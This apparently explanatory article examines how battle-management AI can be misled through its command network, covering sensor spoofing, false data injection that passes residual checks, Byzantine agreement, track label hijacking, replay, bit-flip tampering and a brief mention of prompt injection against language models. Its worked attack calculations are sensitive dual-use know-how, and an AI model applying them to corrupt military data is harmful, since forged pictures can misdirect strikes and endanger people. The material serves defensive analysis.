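# Adversarial attacks on military AI through command networks, and the corruption of its data

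## How battle-management AI depends on its network

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. A battle-management system is software that supports this work by gathering reports from sensors and units, maintaining a picture of the fight, and helping match forces or weapons to targets. Militaries have been adding AI to such software for about a decade, at first to pick objects out of drone video and later to combine reports from many sources, rank targets and draft plans. The software is connected to the battlefield only through its command network, which consists of the radios, satellite links, cables, servers and gateways that carry reports and orders. Anyone who can change what the network carries can therefore cause the AI to make errors without altering the model.

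### Where such AI is in use

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it worked in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture. It then identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and drafted a course of action, including which munition to use. A commander could choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. From late 2024 the system also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which could generate target lists and rank them. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work and turned to OpenAI and others.

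Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both men were promoting the system, and neither number measures how much AI contributed to any one strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the extent of AI's use unclear. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

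Russia's nearest equivalent, Svod, is more modest. It combines drone and satellite feeds, maps and unit status into a shared picture for tactical commanders, and NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* judges that its AI mainly filters data and prioritises targets. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov planned for every group of troops to have it by September 2026 and, as www1.ru (2025) reported, said it works with "trusted devices". A separate Russian program, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* credits it with cutting the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

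Chinese systems are harder to judge, because much of the evidence is publicity. The arms maker Norinco showed a video of a system that models the battlefield from drone data, tracks targets and drafts strike plans, while humans give the command to fire. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) also reports that the Chinese army had used the system in an exercise. In August 2026 China unveiled another system, for coordinating mass air strikes. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) says it helps choose targets and allocate resources.

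A senior officer says in Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* that Israel uses AI in command systems from the General Staff down. One Israeli system, Rom, turns radar and other sensor data into an air picture and alerts troops to hostile drones. *ガザ攻撃における AI 意思決定支援システムの運用とその様相* (寺内, 2026), a Japanese defence-institute paper on the attacks on Gaza, covers four more: Gospel, Lavender, Where's Daddy and Fire Factory.

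As these tools spread, the data they rely on become worth attacking. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy.

### Four layers

The US Army has published enough about its new system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to show where its data are held and who handles them. NGC2 is meant to replace seventeen separate battle command systems, by the count in Modern War Institute's *Our Network Can't Be the First Obstacle in the Fight*. Staffs using those systems had to enter the same data several times and reconcile the results by hand.

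The plan has four layers. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tried out the prototype, explains them from the bottom up in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*. The transport layer includes the radios and carries messages. The integration layer brings different kinds of feeds together and passes them to the data layer, which is the shared store. Soldiers work with the results through programs in the application layer.

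Army writers disagree about what the second layer is. Ellis treats "integration" and "infrastructure" as two names for it, while Smith (2026), in *NGC2*, defines infrastructure as the hardware that hosts the software. According to War on the Rocks, the integration layer also uses machine learning to triage and organise incoming data. If that is how the finished system works, a model will sort the data before the commander's own AI tools receive it.

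U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls the data layer the heart of the system, where every echelon from squad to corps is to draw on the same sources. According to U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril is the lead contractor, with its Lattice software used alongside Palantir's Foundry, and Raft supplies the registries and the tools that convert data from one form to another. Staff at these firms, or an intruder using their accounts or software updates, might reach data that a whole division relies on.

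The top layer is growing fastest. Ellis recalls eight applications at one large Army experiment and thirty or forty at the next, in July 2026. In October the Army gave nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to write more (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). More than sixty firms were already contributing to NGC2. NGC2 is also no longer confined to two trial divisions, and III Armored Corps has become the first formation to give up an older network for it (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Smith lists cyber security among the project's hurdles, and a 2025 Army security memo was much blunter about an early prototype.

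### The path of one report

Suppose an air-defence radar detects an unknown aircraft. Most modern air-defence networks would then carry out some version of each step below.

A radar measures distance from the delay of the echo and bearing from the direction of the antenna. A computer turns these into a short message with a position, a time, the radar's identity and usually some measure of accuracy. Everyone who uses the message relies on the radar being aligned, its clock being right and its software being what the manufacturer shipped. A maintainer or whoever supplies the updates could upset any of these. An enemy transmitter could also send pulses that the receiver takes for echoes. *A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest version of the danger, in which an attacker compromises the sensors, and the command system collects false data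 and issues wrong commands.

The radar's message travels by radio over whatever link is available, which may be Link 16 (a line-of-sight data link that NATO forces use), a satellite or, in NGC2, a private 5G network. The receiver needs to know that the message came from the radar and was not changed on the way. Strong encryption and authentication (proof of who sent a message) can establish both. If they are weak, an attacker with a transmitter in range may be able to change the traffic. Someone who controls a relay station or has captured a working radio with its keys may be able to do so even if they are strong.

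Different links use different message formats, so a gateway translates between them. It normally has to open each message to do this, so the protection on the radio leg ends at the gateway and new protection starts on the other side. Receivers therefore rely on the gateway's administrators and conversion tables. An intruder who altered one rule for converting positions or identity codes would affect every report that passes through, without having to forge any radio messages.

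**The shared data store.** The report becomes a record, with tags for its source and time. Its safety depends on access control, the rules that limit what each user, device or program may read or change. Many users, devices and programs can legitimately reach such a store. Smith lists systems whose data NGC2 should integrate, from the Army's payroll system to Maven and the Android tablets that soldiers carry. A false record also lasts longer than a false radio message, because other programs copy it and may keep using the copy after somebody corrects the original.

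Sensor fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. It keeps a track for each known object, which is a running estimate of the object's position, movement and identity. When a report arrives, the software predicts where each tracked object should be, compares the report with those predictions, and either assigns it to a track or starts a new one. It then moves the track's estimate part of the way towards the report. If a report with a weight of one quarter puts an aircraft 400 metres east of its predicted position, the software moves the estimate 100 metres east. Reports marked as highly accurate normally get more weight, so a forged accuracy figure can matter as much as a forged position. The software usually discards a report that is too far from every prediction. Its designers chose these weights and limits to handle random sensor errors, not errors an enemy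 introduces deliberately.

Ahmad and colleagues divide the AI recommendation stage into three steps: estimating the situation from the features that matter, comparing it with the commander's desired outcome to generate possible plans, and choosing the best plan for the resources available. The model therefore depends on records about its own side as much as on the aircraft's track. If someone changes the database so that the nearest missile battery appears to be out of ammunition, a sound model will recommend another battery. Data about friendly forces also matters far from any target. Janes reported that China's air force has put software on tanker aircraft that plans refuelling in real time from the fuel levels of friendly aircraft nearby.

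Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. CSIS finds the same principle in Russian doctrine. How much this protects against bad data depends on what the human can check in the time available. Ellis reported processing times under four minutes per target in NGC2 trials, but did not say how much of that time was spent on checking. An officer who opens the evidence behind a recommendation may well be reading records from the same store that gave the model false data. Calling the radar crew, or using a sensor that reports by another route, would provide an independent check.

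The order then goes out over the same network, and the results come back the same way. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) divide an air-defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill. Maven automates part of the last step; Klare reports that it can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. A false damage report could therefore affect which targets it lists next.

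### What an attacker on a link can do

Security engineers classify the harm from an attack by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority. Availability means that users can get the data and use the system when they need to. Ahmad and colleagues open their review with military cases of lost confidentiality and availability: the Allied breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher, the leak of some 91,000 US records on the war in Afghanistan, and American cyber-attacks in 2019 that impaired Iranian missile-control systems. Their example of lost integrity, the compromised sensors, is hypothetical.

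An attacker who has reached a link may have anywhere from very little to nearly complete control over it. The table is ordered roughly from least to most control.

| Ability | What the attacker does | Property lost | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Jams a radio, floods a link or cuts it | Availability | Reports go missing and tracks go stale |
| Listen | Reads reports, or only notes who transmits and when | Confidentiality | None directly, but the enemy learns what the commander knows |
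| Replay | Records a genuine message and sends it again later | Integrity | An old position appears as a current one |
| Alter | Changes a message on its way | Integrity | A real object appears in the wrong place or with the wrong identity |
| Insert | Sends a new message that receivers accept | Integrity | An object appears that does not exist |
| Act as a legitimate user | Uses stolen credentials, a captured device or an insider's access | Potentially all three | Any of the above, under a genuine name |

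The order is a rule of thumb. Changing a radio message in transit is often harder than inserting a new one, but inside a gateway the two are about equally easy. Replay fits the integrity column a little awkwardly, since each message is unaltered and only its timing is wrong. Blocking can also do more than its low place suggests. An attacker who blocks the reports from only one radar makes the picture false by omission, without reading or forging any messages.

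In the last row, the network's own protection helps the attacker, because it encrypts and authenticates the impostor's messages like everyone else's. The reliability of Belousov's assurance about trusted devices therefore depends on how well Russia can tell who is holding them.

The rows also differ in how soon anyone notices the problem. The Modern War Institute article opens with a squad leader whose feed glitches and lags, which breaks trust and slows the formation. The squad leader notices this failure of availability at once. CSIS lists unreliable data links among the reasons an earlier Russian command system disappointed, and Russian units had also discovered that problem themselves. If an attacker instead alters or inserts reports, the screen may keep working normally, so its users may not notice.

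### Attacks on the model, the data and the scene

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the data a model learns from or acts on, intended to make the model err. In a 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Shaza Arif names sensors, communication links and the places where data are stored and labelled as possible targets. The two main types of attack differ in timing. Poisoning changes the data from which a model learns or retrieves facts, so the damage may be done long before a battle and appear only during it. Evasion changes the inputs to a model already in use. Arif gives the examples of poisoned training data that cause a sonar classifier to confuse friendly and hostile ships, and an evasion attack that disrupts a radar in operation.

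Data corruption is a wider term, covering any unauthorised change that makes stored or transmitted data false, whether or not a model is involved or anyone notices. If an intruder moves an aircraft's recorded position by ten kilometres, a model that recommends intercepting it at the false position has worked correctly on false data, and a clerk with a paper map would have made the same mistake. The term overlaps with evasion when the intruder made the change to mislead a model. Some evasion attacks, however, exploit the model's own peculiarities, such as the single-pixel changes Arif mentions, which a person would probably ignore.

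Data can also be false without an attacker. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps had not shown the site's conversion from military to civilian use, and that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials, however, told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and AI's role is still unclear. The case is not evidence of an attack on the data, but it shows that a false record can remain uncorrected until a strike.

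Decoys and camouflage change what the sensor observes, whereas a network attack leaves the scene unchanged and falsifies the report. A camera pointed at an inflatable tank records an accurate image of a fake object. Ciphers and passwords cannot expose the deception because the resulting report is authentic at every step from the sensor to the commander. Authentication cannot detect fake radar echoes either, because although they travel by radio, they enter through the sensor's antenna before any message exists.

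### Whether AI adds a danger of its own

There is a good argument that AI merely inherits the weaknesses of its network. Forged reports are older than computers, and everything on the aircraft's path up to the recommendation could exist without AI. False reports can now spread further, but that is because the data is pooled, which an army could do without AI. With seventeen separate systems, an error in one often stopped there until somebody typed it into the next. Retyping wasted soldiers' time, but it also gave a person a chance to notice the error. A shared data layer removes the retyping and the chance to check that came with it. Pooling may even help the defender, because software that holds reports from many independent sensors can compare them and find the one that disagrees.

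Learned models can also fail in ways that older software does not. Poisoned training data can leave a fault in a model even after the data are removed. A language model that reads messages may obey an instruction hidden in one of them, an attack known as prompt injection. A system that produces targets in minutes also leaves people less time to question them. To help distinguish new weaknesses from those that older systems share, testers can give the same false data to the AI, conventional software and a human staff, and check whether the AI does worse.

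## Mathematical results on false reports in a fused picture

Sensor fusion is the step at which a false report first mixes with true ones. It is also the step that mathematicians understand best, because most fusion software computes some form of weighted average, and how far a false number will move an average is simple to calculate. The mathematical results hold whether the estimate goes to an AI model, older software or an officer.

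### A weighted average and its error check

In an invented example, two honest sensors measure the distance to an aircraft. One reports 50.0 km and the other 50.4 km, each with a standard deviation of 1 km, meaning that about two thirds of its readings fall within 1 km of the truth. Software usually combines such reports by inverse-variance weighting, which gives each report a weight of one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the errors are independent and the stated deviations are right, no other weighting has a smaller expected error. Here both weights are 1, so the estimate is 50.2 km. Its variance is one divided by the sum of the weights, or 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.71 km.

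An attacker now inserts a third report, which gives the distance as 52.0 km with a claimed standard deviation of only 0.2 km. Before accepting it, the software runs a residual test. The residual is the gap between the report and the current estimate, here 1.8 km. The software squares the residual and divides it by the variance expected from chance alone, which is the estimate's variance plus the report's. The result is 3.24/(0.5 + 0.04) = 6.0. If errors follow a normal distribution, genuine reports score above 6.63 only one time in a hundred, so a designer might well set the limit there, and the false report would pass.

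The false report has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, while the two honest sensors have a combined weight of 2. The new estimate is (2 × 50.2 + 25 × 52.0)/27 ≈ 51.87 km, and its stated standard deviation falls to 0.19 km. If the honest sensors' combined estimate of 50.2 km was right, the new estimate is wrong by 1.67 km, almost nine times the standard deviation that downstream software receives with it.

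Most of this damage comes from the false claim about accuracy. If the attacker had claimed 1 km, the report would have scored only 2.16 on the test. Claiming 0.2 km made the report easier to detect, but it raised the score less than threefold while raising the report's weight twenty-five-fold. A designer can remove this advantage by having the system assign each source a standard deviation based on the system's own records. If the system assigns this source 1 km, the estimate moves only to 50.8 km. However, a sensor's accuracy varies with range and weather, and a fixed figure ignores that variation. The remedy also fails if the attacker has taken over a sensor that is in fact accurate to 0.2 km.

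In this example, the residual test prevents any single accepted report from moving the estimate by more than about 1.8 km, whatever its stated accuracy. However, an attacker can send several over time. After the first false report, a genuine report of 50.2 km would pull the estimate back by only 60 metres. If each later false report lies slightly beyond the current estimate, and the estimate reaches about 52.8 km, the genuine report will fail the test and the software will discard it as an outlier. Real trackers increase their stated uncertainty between reports to allow for the target's movement. This restores some of the influence of genuine reports, but it also lets false reports further from the estimate pass the test.

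### False reports that agree with one another

The invented attacker relied on the test's tolerance for small disagreements, but a cleverer attack adds no disagreement at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter first presented this result in 2009 and gave the full account in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). False data injection means inserting or altering reports to move an estimate without triggering the error checks. They studied the control room of a power grid, where software works out the state of the network from meter readings, but the algebra is the same for any set of sensors.

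They write the measurements as

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m measurements and e is the list of errors. The matrix H describes the sensors: multiplied by any state x, it gives what each of them would read if it made no error. The estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights, one over each sensor's variance. With a single unknown this is just the weighted average from the example. To look for bad data, the software computes the residual z − Hx̂ and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold.

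Suppose the attacker picks any shift c and adds a = Hc to the measurements. The estimate becomes

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

so it moves by exactly c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), and the two Hc terms cancel, leaving the old residual z − Hx̂. If the original data passed the test, the corrupted data pass too. Tightening the threshold does not help, since the attack leaves the tested number as it was, and a stricter limit only throws out more honest data. In plain terms, the attacker has sent the readings that honest sensors would have sent if the aircraft had been somewhere else.

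With three sensors measuring one distance, H is a column of three ones, so Hc adds the same number to all three reports and the attacker has to control every sensor. Liu and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack always exists once the attacker controls more than m − n measurements, which here means all three. Fewer can be enough when each sensor measures only a small part of the system. In simulations of a standard test power grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker trying to set one state variable to a chosen false value needed to control only 10 meters in most cases. Similarly, if only one radar can detect an aircraft at the edge of coverage, there is no other report to check against, and controlling that radar is enough.

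The attacker also has to know H. In a grid that means knowing the current layout of the network, which changes with daily maintenance and which normally only the control centre has. For an air picture it means knowing where the radars stand, how they are aligned and which of them can see the target. Because range and bearing are not linear functions of map position, the false radar readings that fit a given shift depend on where the aircraft really is, so the attacker would first need a fairly accurate track of it. Liu and colleagues say that knowledge of H and the access needed for the attack are both hard to get. They also warn that their simplified linear model may overstate the effect on large grids, and they think experienced operators might notice something odd.

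An intruder who can alter a gateway's conversion rule, though, may be able to produce exactly the pattern Hc without knowing the sensor layout or having access to any radar. This works if every report passes through that gateway as a map position and receives the same constant offset.

Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set is a group of n measurements that determines the whole state without any others. If the attacker cannot change those measurements, the false addition must be zero on each of them. Because they determine the whole state, the only shift c that adds zero to all of them is zero. Bobba and colleagues also considered independent checks on selected state variables. For one aircraft, the measurements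 from a single trustworthy radar that measures the aircraft's full position would serve as a protected basic set, provided they reach the fusion software unaltered.

The theorem rules out only attacks that leave the residual unchanged. In the worked example, the attacker could not reach either honest sensor, and each alone could have fixed the distance, but the estimate still moved by 1.67 km. Liu and colleagues also analyse this kind of attack, in which the false data fit imperfectly but well enough to pass the test. Protected sensors therefore work best when combined with limits on the weight that any other source can claim.

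### Getting every node to use the same report

The results so far assume that one computer does all the fusing. In many networks, each headquarters or vehicle keeps its own copy of the picture, and a compromised node can send different reports to different neighbours. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when honest nodes can still agree. The US Army and its ballistic missile defence command helped pay for the research, and one of the paper's examples is a radar site feeding several computers.

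"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of them, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In the radar case, the commander is the radar and the lieutenants are the computers that use its data.

With three generals and one traitor, no method works if messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have been told "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he sees the same messages in both cases. With a fourth general, the loyal ones can compare what they heard and take the majority. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four and two require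 seven. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, does not lower this number.

With signed messages, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, provided nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. A lieutenant can no longer misreport what the commander said, and if a commander signs two conflicting orders, those orders prove he is a traitor. Signatures alone do not stop someone from resending an old message, so Lamport and colleagues add that each message in a series needs its own sequence number.

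Both bounds concern agreement, and headquarters can all agree on a wrong value. A captured radar signs its false reports with its own valid key. If the 52.0 km report in the example came from such a radar, signatures would ensure that every headquarters computed the same 51.87 km. Lamport and colleagues say that when an input is faulty, their methods can only make all processors use the same value, so an important input needs several separate devices to measure it.

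### One report counted twice

A network can also accidentally make a false report look confirmed. Suppose the false report of 52.0 km reaches headquarters both by radio and through a neighbouring unit, and the fusion software treats the two copies as reports from separate sensors. Even with the safer rule that assigns each a standard deviation of 1 km, the estimate moves to (2 × 50.2 + 52.0 + 52.0)/4 = 51.1 km, where a single copy would have moved it to 50.8 km. The stated standard deviation shrinks from 0.58 to 0.50 km, although the second copy adds no information. The residual test is also easier for the second copy to pass. The first copy scored 2.16, but the second scores only 1.08 because the first has already pulled the estimate towards 52.0 km.

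If the raw report carries a unique number, the software can drop the duplicate. This is harder when the neighbouring unit has already merged the report into its own track and sends only the track. The false report is then averaged with others, and headquarters cannot subtract it without knowing what was merged. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) proposes an algorithm that records such shared information in networks with no fusion centre. Because full records take up a lot of data, the algorithm records some of the dependencies and bounds the rest.

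Engineers who cannot keep these records often use covariance intersection, a cautious rule that combines two estimates without assuming that they are independent, and so never counts a repeated report as new evidence. For a single quantity such as distance, the rule keeps the estimate with the smaller stated variance. It therefore defends very well against the false report if the system assigns the variance, but very badly if the attacker does.

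If more than half the sensors are honest, the median, or middle value, always stays within the range of the honest reports, however extreme the false ones are. It also does not depend on the sensors' claimed accuracy. The estimate starts at 50.2 km, and the table shows where it ends up under each rule.

| Rule | Attacker claims 0.2 km | System assigns 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 51.87 km | 50.80 km |
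| The same, with the false report counted twice | 51.93 km | 51.10 km |
| Covariance intersection of the honest pair's estimate with the false report | 52.00 km | 50.20 km |
| Median of the three reports | 50.40 km | 50.40 km |

The median is somewhat less precise than the average when nobody is attacking. For three honest sensors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 km, the median's error has a standard deviation of about 0.67 km, against 0.58 km for the average. Duplicates must also be removed before the median is taken, because two copies of the false report would make up half the list.

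### Attack and detection in recent tracking research

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies these ideas to simulations with moving targets and several sensors. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao, 2026) simulates four mobile agents that search for an intruder and pool their measurements in one shared estimate. An agent that came too close to the intruder began to report false ranges. Without a defence, the agents chased a badly wrong position while the computed uncertainty stayed fairly low. This is the same failure as in the worked example, but with a moving target.

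Their defence estimates which agents an attacker has compromised, using security alerts and a model of how an intrusion spreads between agents. It then drops those agents' measurements and returns to the last trusted position of the target. Around that position it draws a circle covering everywhere the target could have reached since, and sends clean agents to search inside it. The agents found or recovered the target in all 250 simulated runs. The median time was 52 seconds in the 104 runs where a vulnerable agent had found the target first, and 39 seconds in the rest.

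That perfect record is partly due to the set-up. Two of the four agents were assumed to be immune to attack, and the monitoring could miss an intrusion but never raised a false alarm. The attack was also crude. It added about 15 metres to the measured distance, although the sensors had a range of only 10 metres, so a simple check for impossible values would have caught nearly all the false readings.

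*Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (Ghods and Doostmohammadian, 2025) describes a tracker with no central computer. Each agent compares its new measurement with a prediction, ignores the measurement if the gap exceeds a threshold, and then averages its estimate with its neighbours'. With half of the agents under attack, the check cut the mean squared error by about 65% compared with the same tracker without it. Some small injections close to the threshold got through, as expected from the theory.

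The threshold in that system rises when the agents' estimates differ. This avoids false alarms, but it also lets an attacker who can cause disagreement hide larger errors. Each agent also checks its own sensor. That makes sense if the attacker has corrupted the sensor's data, but an attacker who controls the agent's software could skip the check and send neighbours a false estimate. Ghods and Doostmohammadian state that their method needs an honest majority, but in their hardest test they attack exactly half the agents. The good result is encouraging, but the test does not meet that assumption.

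*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) aims to handle an insider with valid cryptographic keys. Its simulations use cars and fixed sensors at city crossroads, with four agents in each scene. The central computer works out what each agent should have been able to see, given the buildings and vehicles blocking its view, and compares that with what the agent reported. Agents that keep contradicting the others lose trust, and their reports lose weight. The system calculates trust from a source's record, much like the assigned deviation in the worked example, but updates it as evidence comes in.

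When one agent reported objects that did not exist, the method removed 94% of the extra error the attack caused, on a measure that combines wrong positions with a wrong count of objects. With two of the four agents compromised, it removed 76% on average. In a third case, an agent hid two real objects. The shared picture was barely affected because other agents could see those objects, and the system still marked the agent as untrustworthy. Hallyburton and Pajic say the main weaknesses are that coordinated attackers can back up each other's false objects and that there is too little to compare where few sensors overlap. They did not study agents that also lie about their field of view.

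False data can change a target's identity as well as its position. In *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking*, Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2026) simulated three sensors that exchange finished tracks and give the same label to tracks that lie close together. The attacker controls the middle sensor's communications and sends a false track that first follows a real target closely enough to share its label. While the real target is in a gap between the sensors' fields of view, the false track moves away and joins a different object, which takes on the label. When the first target reappears, the network treats it as new.

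In a battle-management system, an attack like this might put a friendly aircraft's label on a hostile one. Every position on the screen could still be correct at that moment. The crudest version, in which the false track jumped from one object to the other, also worked, because the matching rule did not check whether any aircraft could move like that. A motion check would stop the jump, but Calatrava and colleagues also computed a smooth path designed to pass such a check.

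The attack assumes that the attacker can read the neighbouring sensors' tracks and tell almost at once when the target has entered a gap. It also assumes that the sensors lack information about one another's coverage, so none can detect that the middle sensor reported something it could not have seen. This last assumption is the easiest to remove, and Hallyburton and Pajic base their defence on this kind of coverage information.

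### Conditions a battlefield may not meet

*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that designers of military autonomy also rely on the assumption used in fusion software, that errors are random and largely independent, when they expect mistakes to average out across a team. An adversary can choose errors that are small, plausible and correlated, and time them for moments such as a handover of tasks. This position paper reports no experiments, so it does not measure how often such an attack would succeed. The mathematics still supports the basic point, because Hc is a set of perfectly correlated errors.

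The Byzantine bounds require that messages between honest nodes arrive and that receivers notice when one is missing. To make missing messages detectable, Lamport and colleagues assume a known maximum delay and clocks that agree to within a known margin. With unsigned messages, a broken link counts toward the number of traitors that the method can tolerate. With signed messages, the method tolerates broken links better, but the honest nodes must still form a connected network. Jamming directly disrupts delivery, and a unit that keeps radio silence to avoid being found looks the same to its neighbours as one that has failed.

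A bound that tolerates one traitor in four protects four radars only if no single intrusion can reach two of them. Radars that share a gateway, a software supplier or a set of keys may fail together, so the theorem should treat them as closer to one general than to four. A network's owner can check for this before a fight by removing, for each shared component, every report that depends on it and seeing whether the remaining sensors still fix the aircraft's position. If they do not, an attacker who controls that component may be able to move the aircraft in the fused picture without raising an alarm.

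## What encryption and access control prevent, and what follows when they are weak

A false report can change an estimate only if it reaches the fusion software, and encryption and access control make that harder. But they consist of several separate protections, and a network can have some without the others.

Encryption by itself provides confidentiality. Message authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. Freshness means the message is new, not a recording of an old one. Access control enforces permissions, which limit what a sender may read or change once the system has identified it. A signed public weather bulletin is authenticated but not confidential, and an encrypted radio link can lack authentication.

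| Protection | Usual means | Attacker ability it removes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Encryption | Reading reports | Note who transmits and when, and perhaps alter messages |
| Message authentication | A tag or digital signature | Altering and inserting | Replay old messages, or send false ones with a stolen key |
| Freshness | A counter or time that the tag covers | Replaying | Delay a message within the permitted limit |
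| Permission | Access control | Part of what an impostor could do | Whatever the real user may do |

Encryption and access control do not stop an attacker from blocking a link. Defending against that takes other measures, such as radios that hop between frequencies or a second route for the same report.

### Changing a message without the key

A stream cipher turns a secret key into a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It flips each message bit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

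Computers usually store the character 3 as hex 33 and the character 7 as hex 37, which differ by one bit. The keystream in this textbook example is arbitrary and unknown to the attacker.

| Step | Binary | Hex |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's character, 3 | 0011 0011 | 33 |
| Keystream | 1010 1001 | A9 |
| Ciphertext | 1001 1010 | 9A |
| Ciphertext after the attacker flips one bit | 1001 1110 | 9E |
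| What the receiver decrypts, 7 | 0011 0111 | 37 |

If an uncompromised radar reports 50.3 km, this flip changes the report to 50.7 km. For a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 km, the residual test would rarely detect the 0.4 km change. A second flip could do more damage by changing a stated standard deviation of 1.2 km to 0.2 km, since the characters 1 and 0 also differ by one bit. That would raise the report's weight 36-fold.

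A longer key would not help, because the attacker never uses the key. But the attacker must know where the digit is in the message, which a fixed message format may reveal. To choose the result, the attacker must also know or guess the original digit. Flipping the same bit without knowing the digit shifts any digit from 0 to 7 by four, but turns 8 or 9 into a symbol that the software would probably reject. The attacker must also be able to change the message in transit, which is much easier at a relay than over the air.

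Authenticated encryption prevents attackers from altering messages undetected. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the ciphertext and sends both. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Changing even one bit of the ciphertext changes the tag the receiver expects, and an attacker cannot compute the new tag without the key. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has about a one in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. Some designers shorten the tag to save bandwidth. With a 32-bit tag, the chance is about one in 4.3 billion per guess, which may be good enough on a link that carries a few messages a second.

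An ordinary checksum catches accidental errors but does not reliably detect tampering, because it involves no secret. With some common checksums, an attacker can alter a message and correct the checksum to match without being able to read either.

The keystream must also never repeat. If a radio encrypts two messages with the same stretch of keystream, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts so that the keystream cancels out, and anyone who knows one message can then read the other. Ciphers avoid this by mixing a number used only once into each message's keystream. In AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, repeating that number can also let an attacker forge authentication tags. A badly designed radio that generates these numbers by counting, and restarts the count after losing power, could therefore lose both secrecy and authentication.

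### Replay

The tag on a genuine report remains valid when someone resends the report. If an attacker records a report about an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second and retransmits it ten minutes later, a receiver that does not check whether the report is fresh could place the aircraft 150 km from its current position.

The usual remedy is to put a counter or the time in the part of the message that the tag covers. The receiver then rejects any message whose count it has already accepted, or any message older than some limit. Counters need memory that survives a restart, and a receiver that joins late has to get the current count from a trusted source. Timestamps need accurate clocks, which many units set from satellite navigation signals that an enemy can jam or imitate.

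With a 30-second limit, an attacker who can hold back a report could release it after the aircraft has flown another 7.5 km, but a tighter limit would discard genuine reports that a poor link had delayed. Fusion software can allow for much of the delay if each report includes its measurement time and the tag covers that time.

### Who holds the keys

In the simplest arrangement, every radio on a net, meaning a group that shares a channel, has the same key. A valid tag then proves only that the sender has the net's key. In a net of 40 radios, a message labeled as coming from one of them could have come from any of the other 39.

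Every member can forge every other member's tag, so Lamport and colleagues' result for signed messages in the Byzantine generals problem does not apply to the net.

Giving each pair of radios its own key would let the receiver tell which radio sent a message, but 40 radios would need 780 keys, and each broadcast would need a separate tag for every listener. Digital signatures avoid both problems. Each radio signs with a private key that no other radio has, and the others check the signature with a matching public key. However, signatures make messages longer and require more computation.

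Soldiers can load keys into radios from a handheld device, or the network can send new keys over the air, encrypted with older ones. Changing keys every day limits how long a stolen one is useful, but a patrol that is out of contact misses the change and drops off the net. The other radios can prevent this by accepting the old key for a while longer, but a captured radio then keeps working for that time too.

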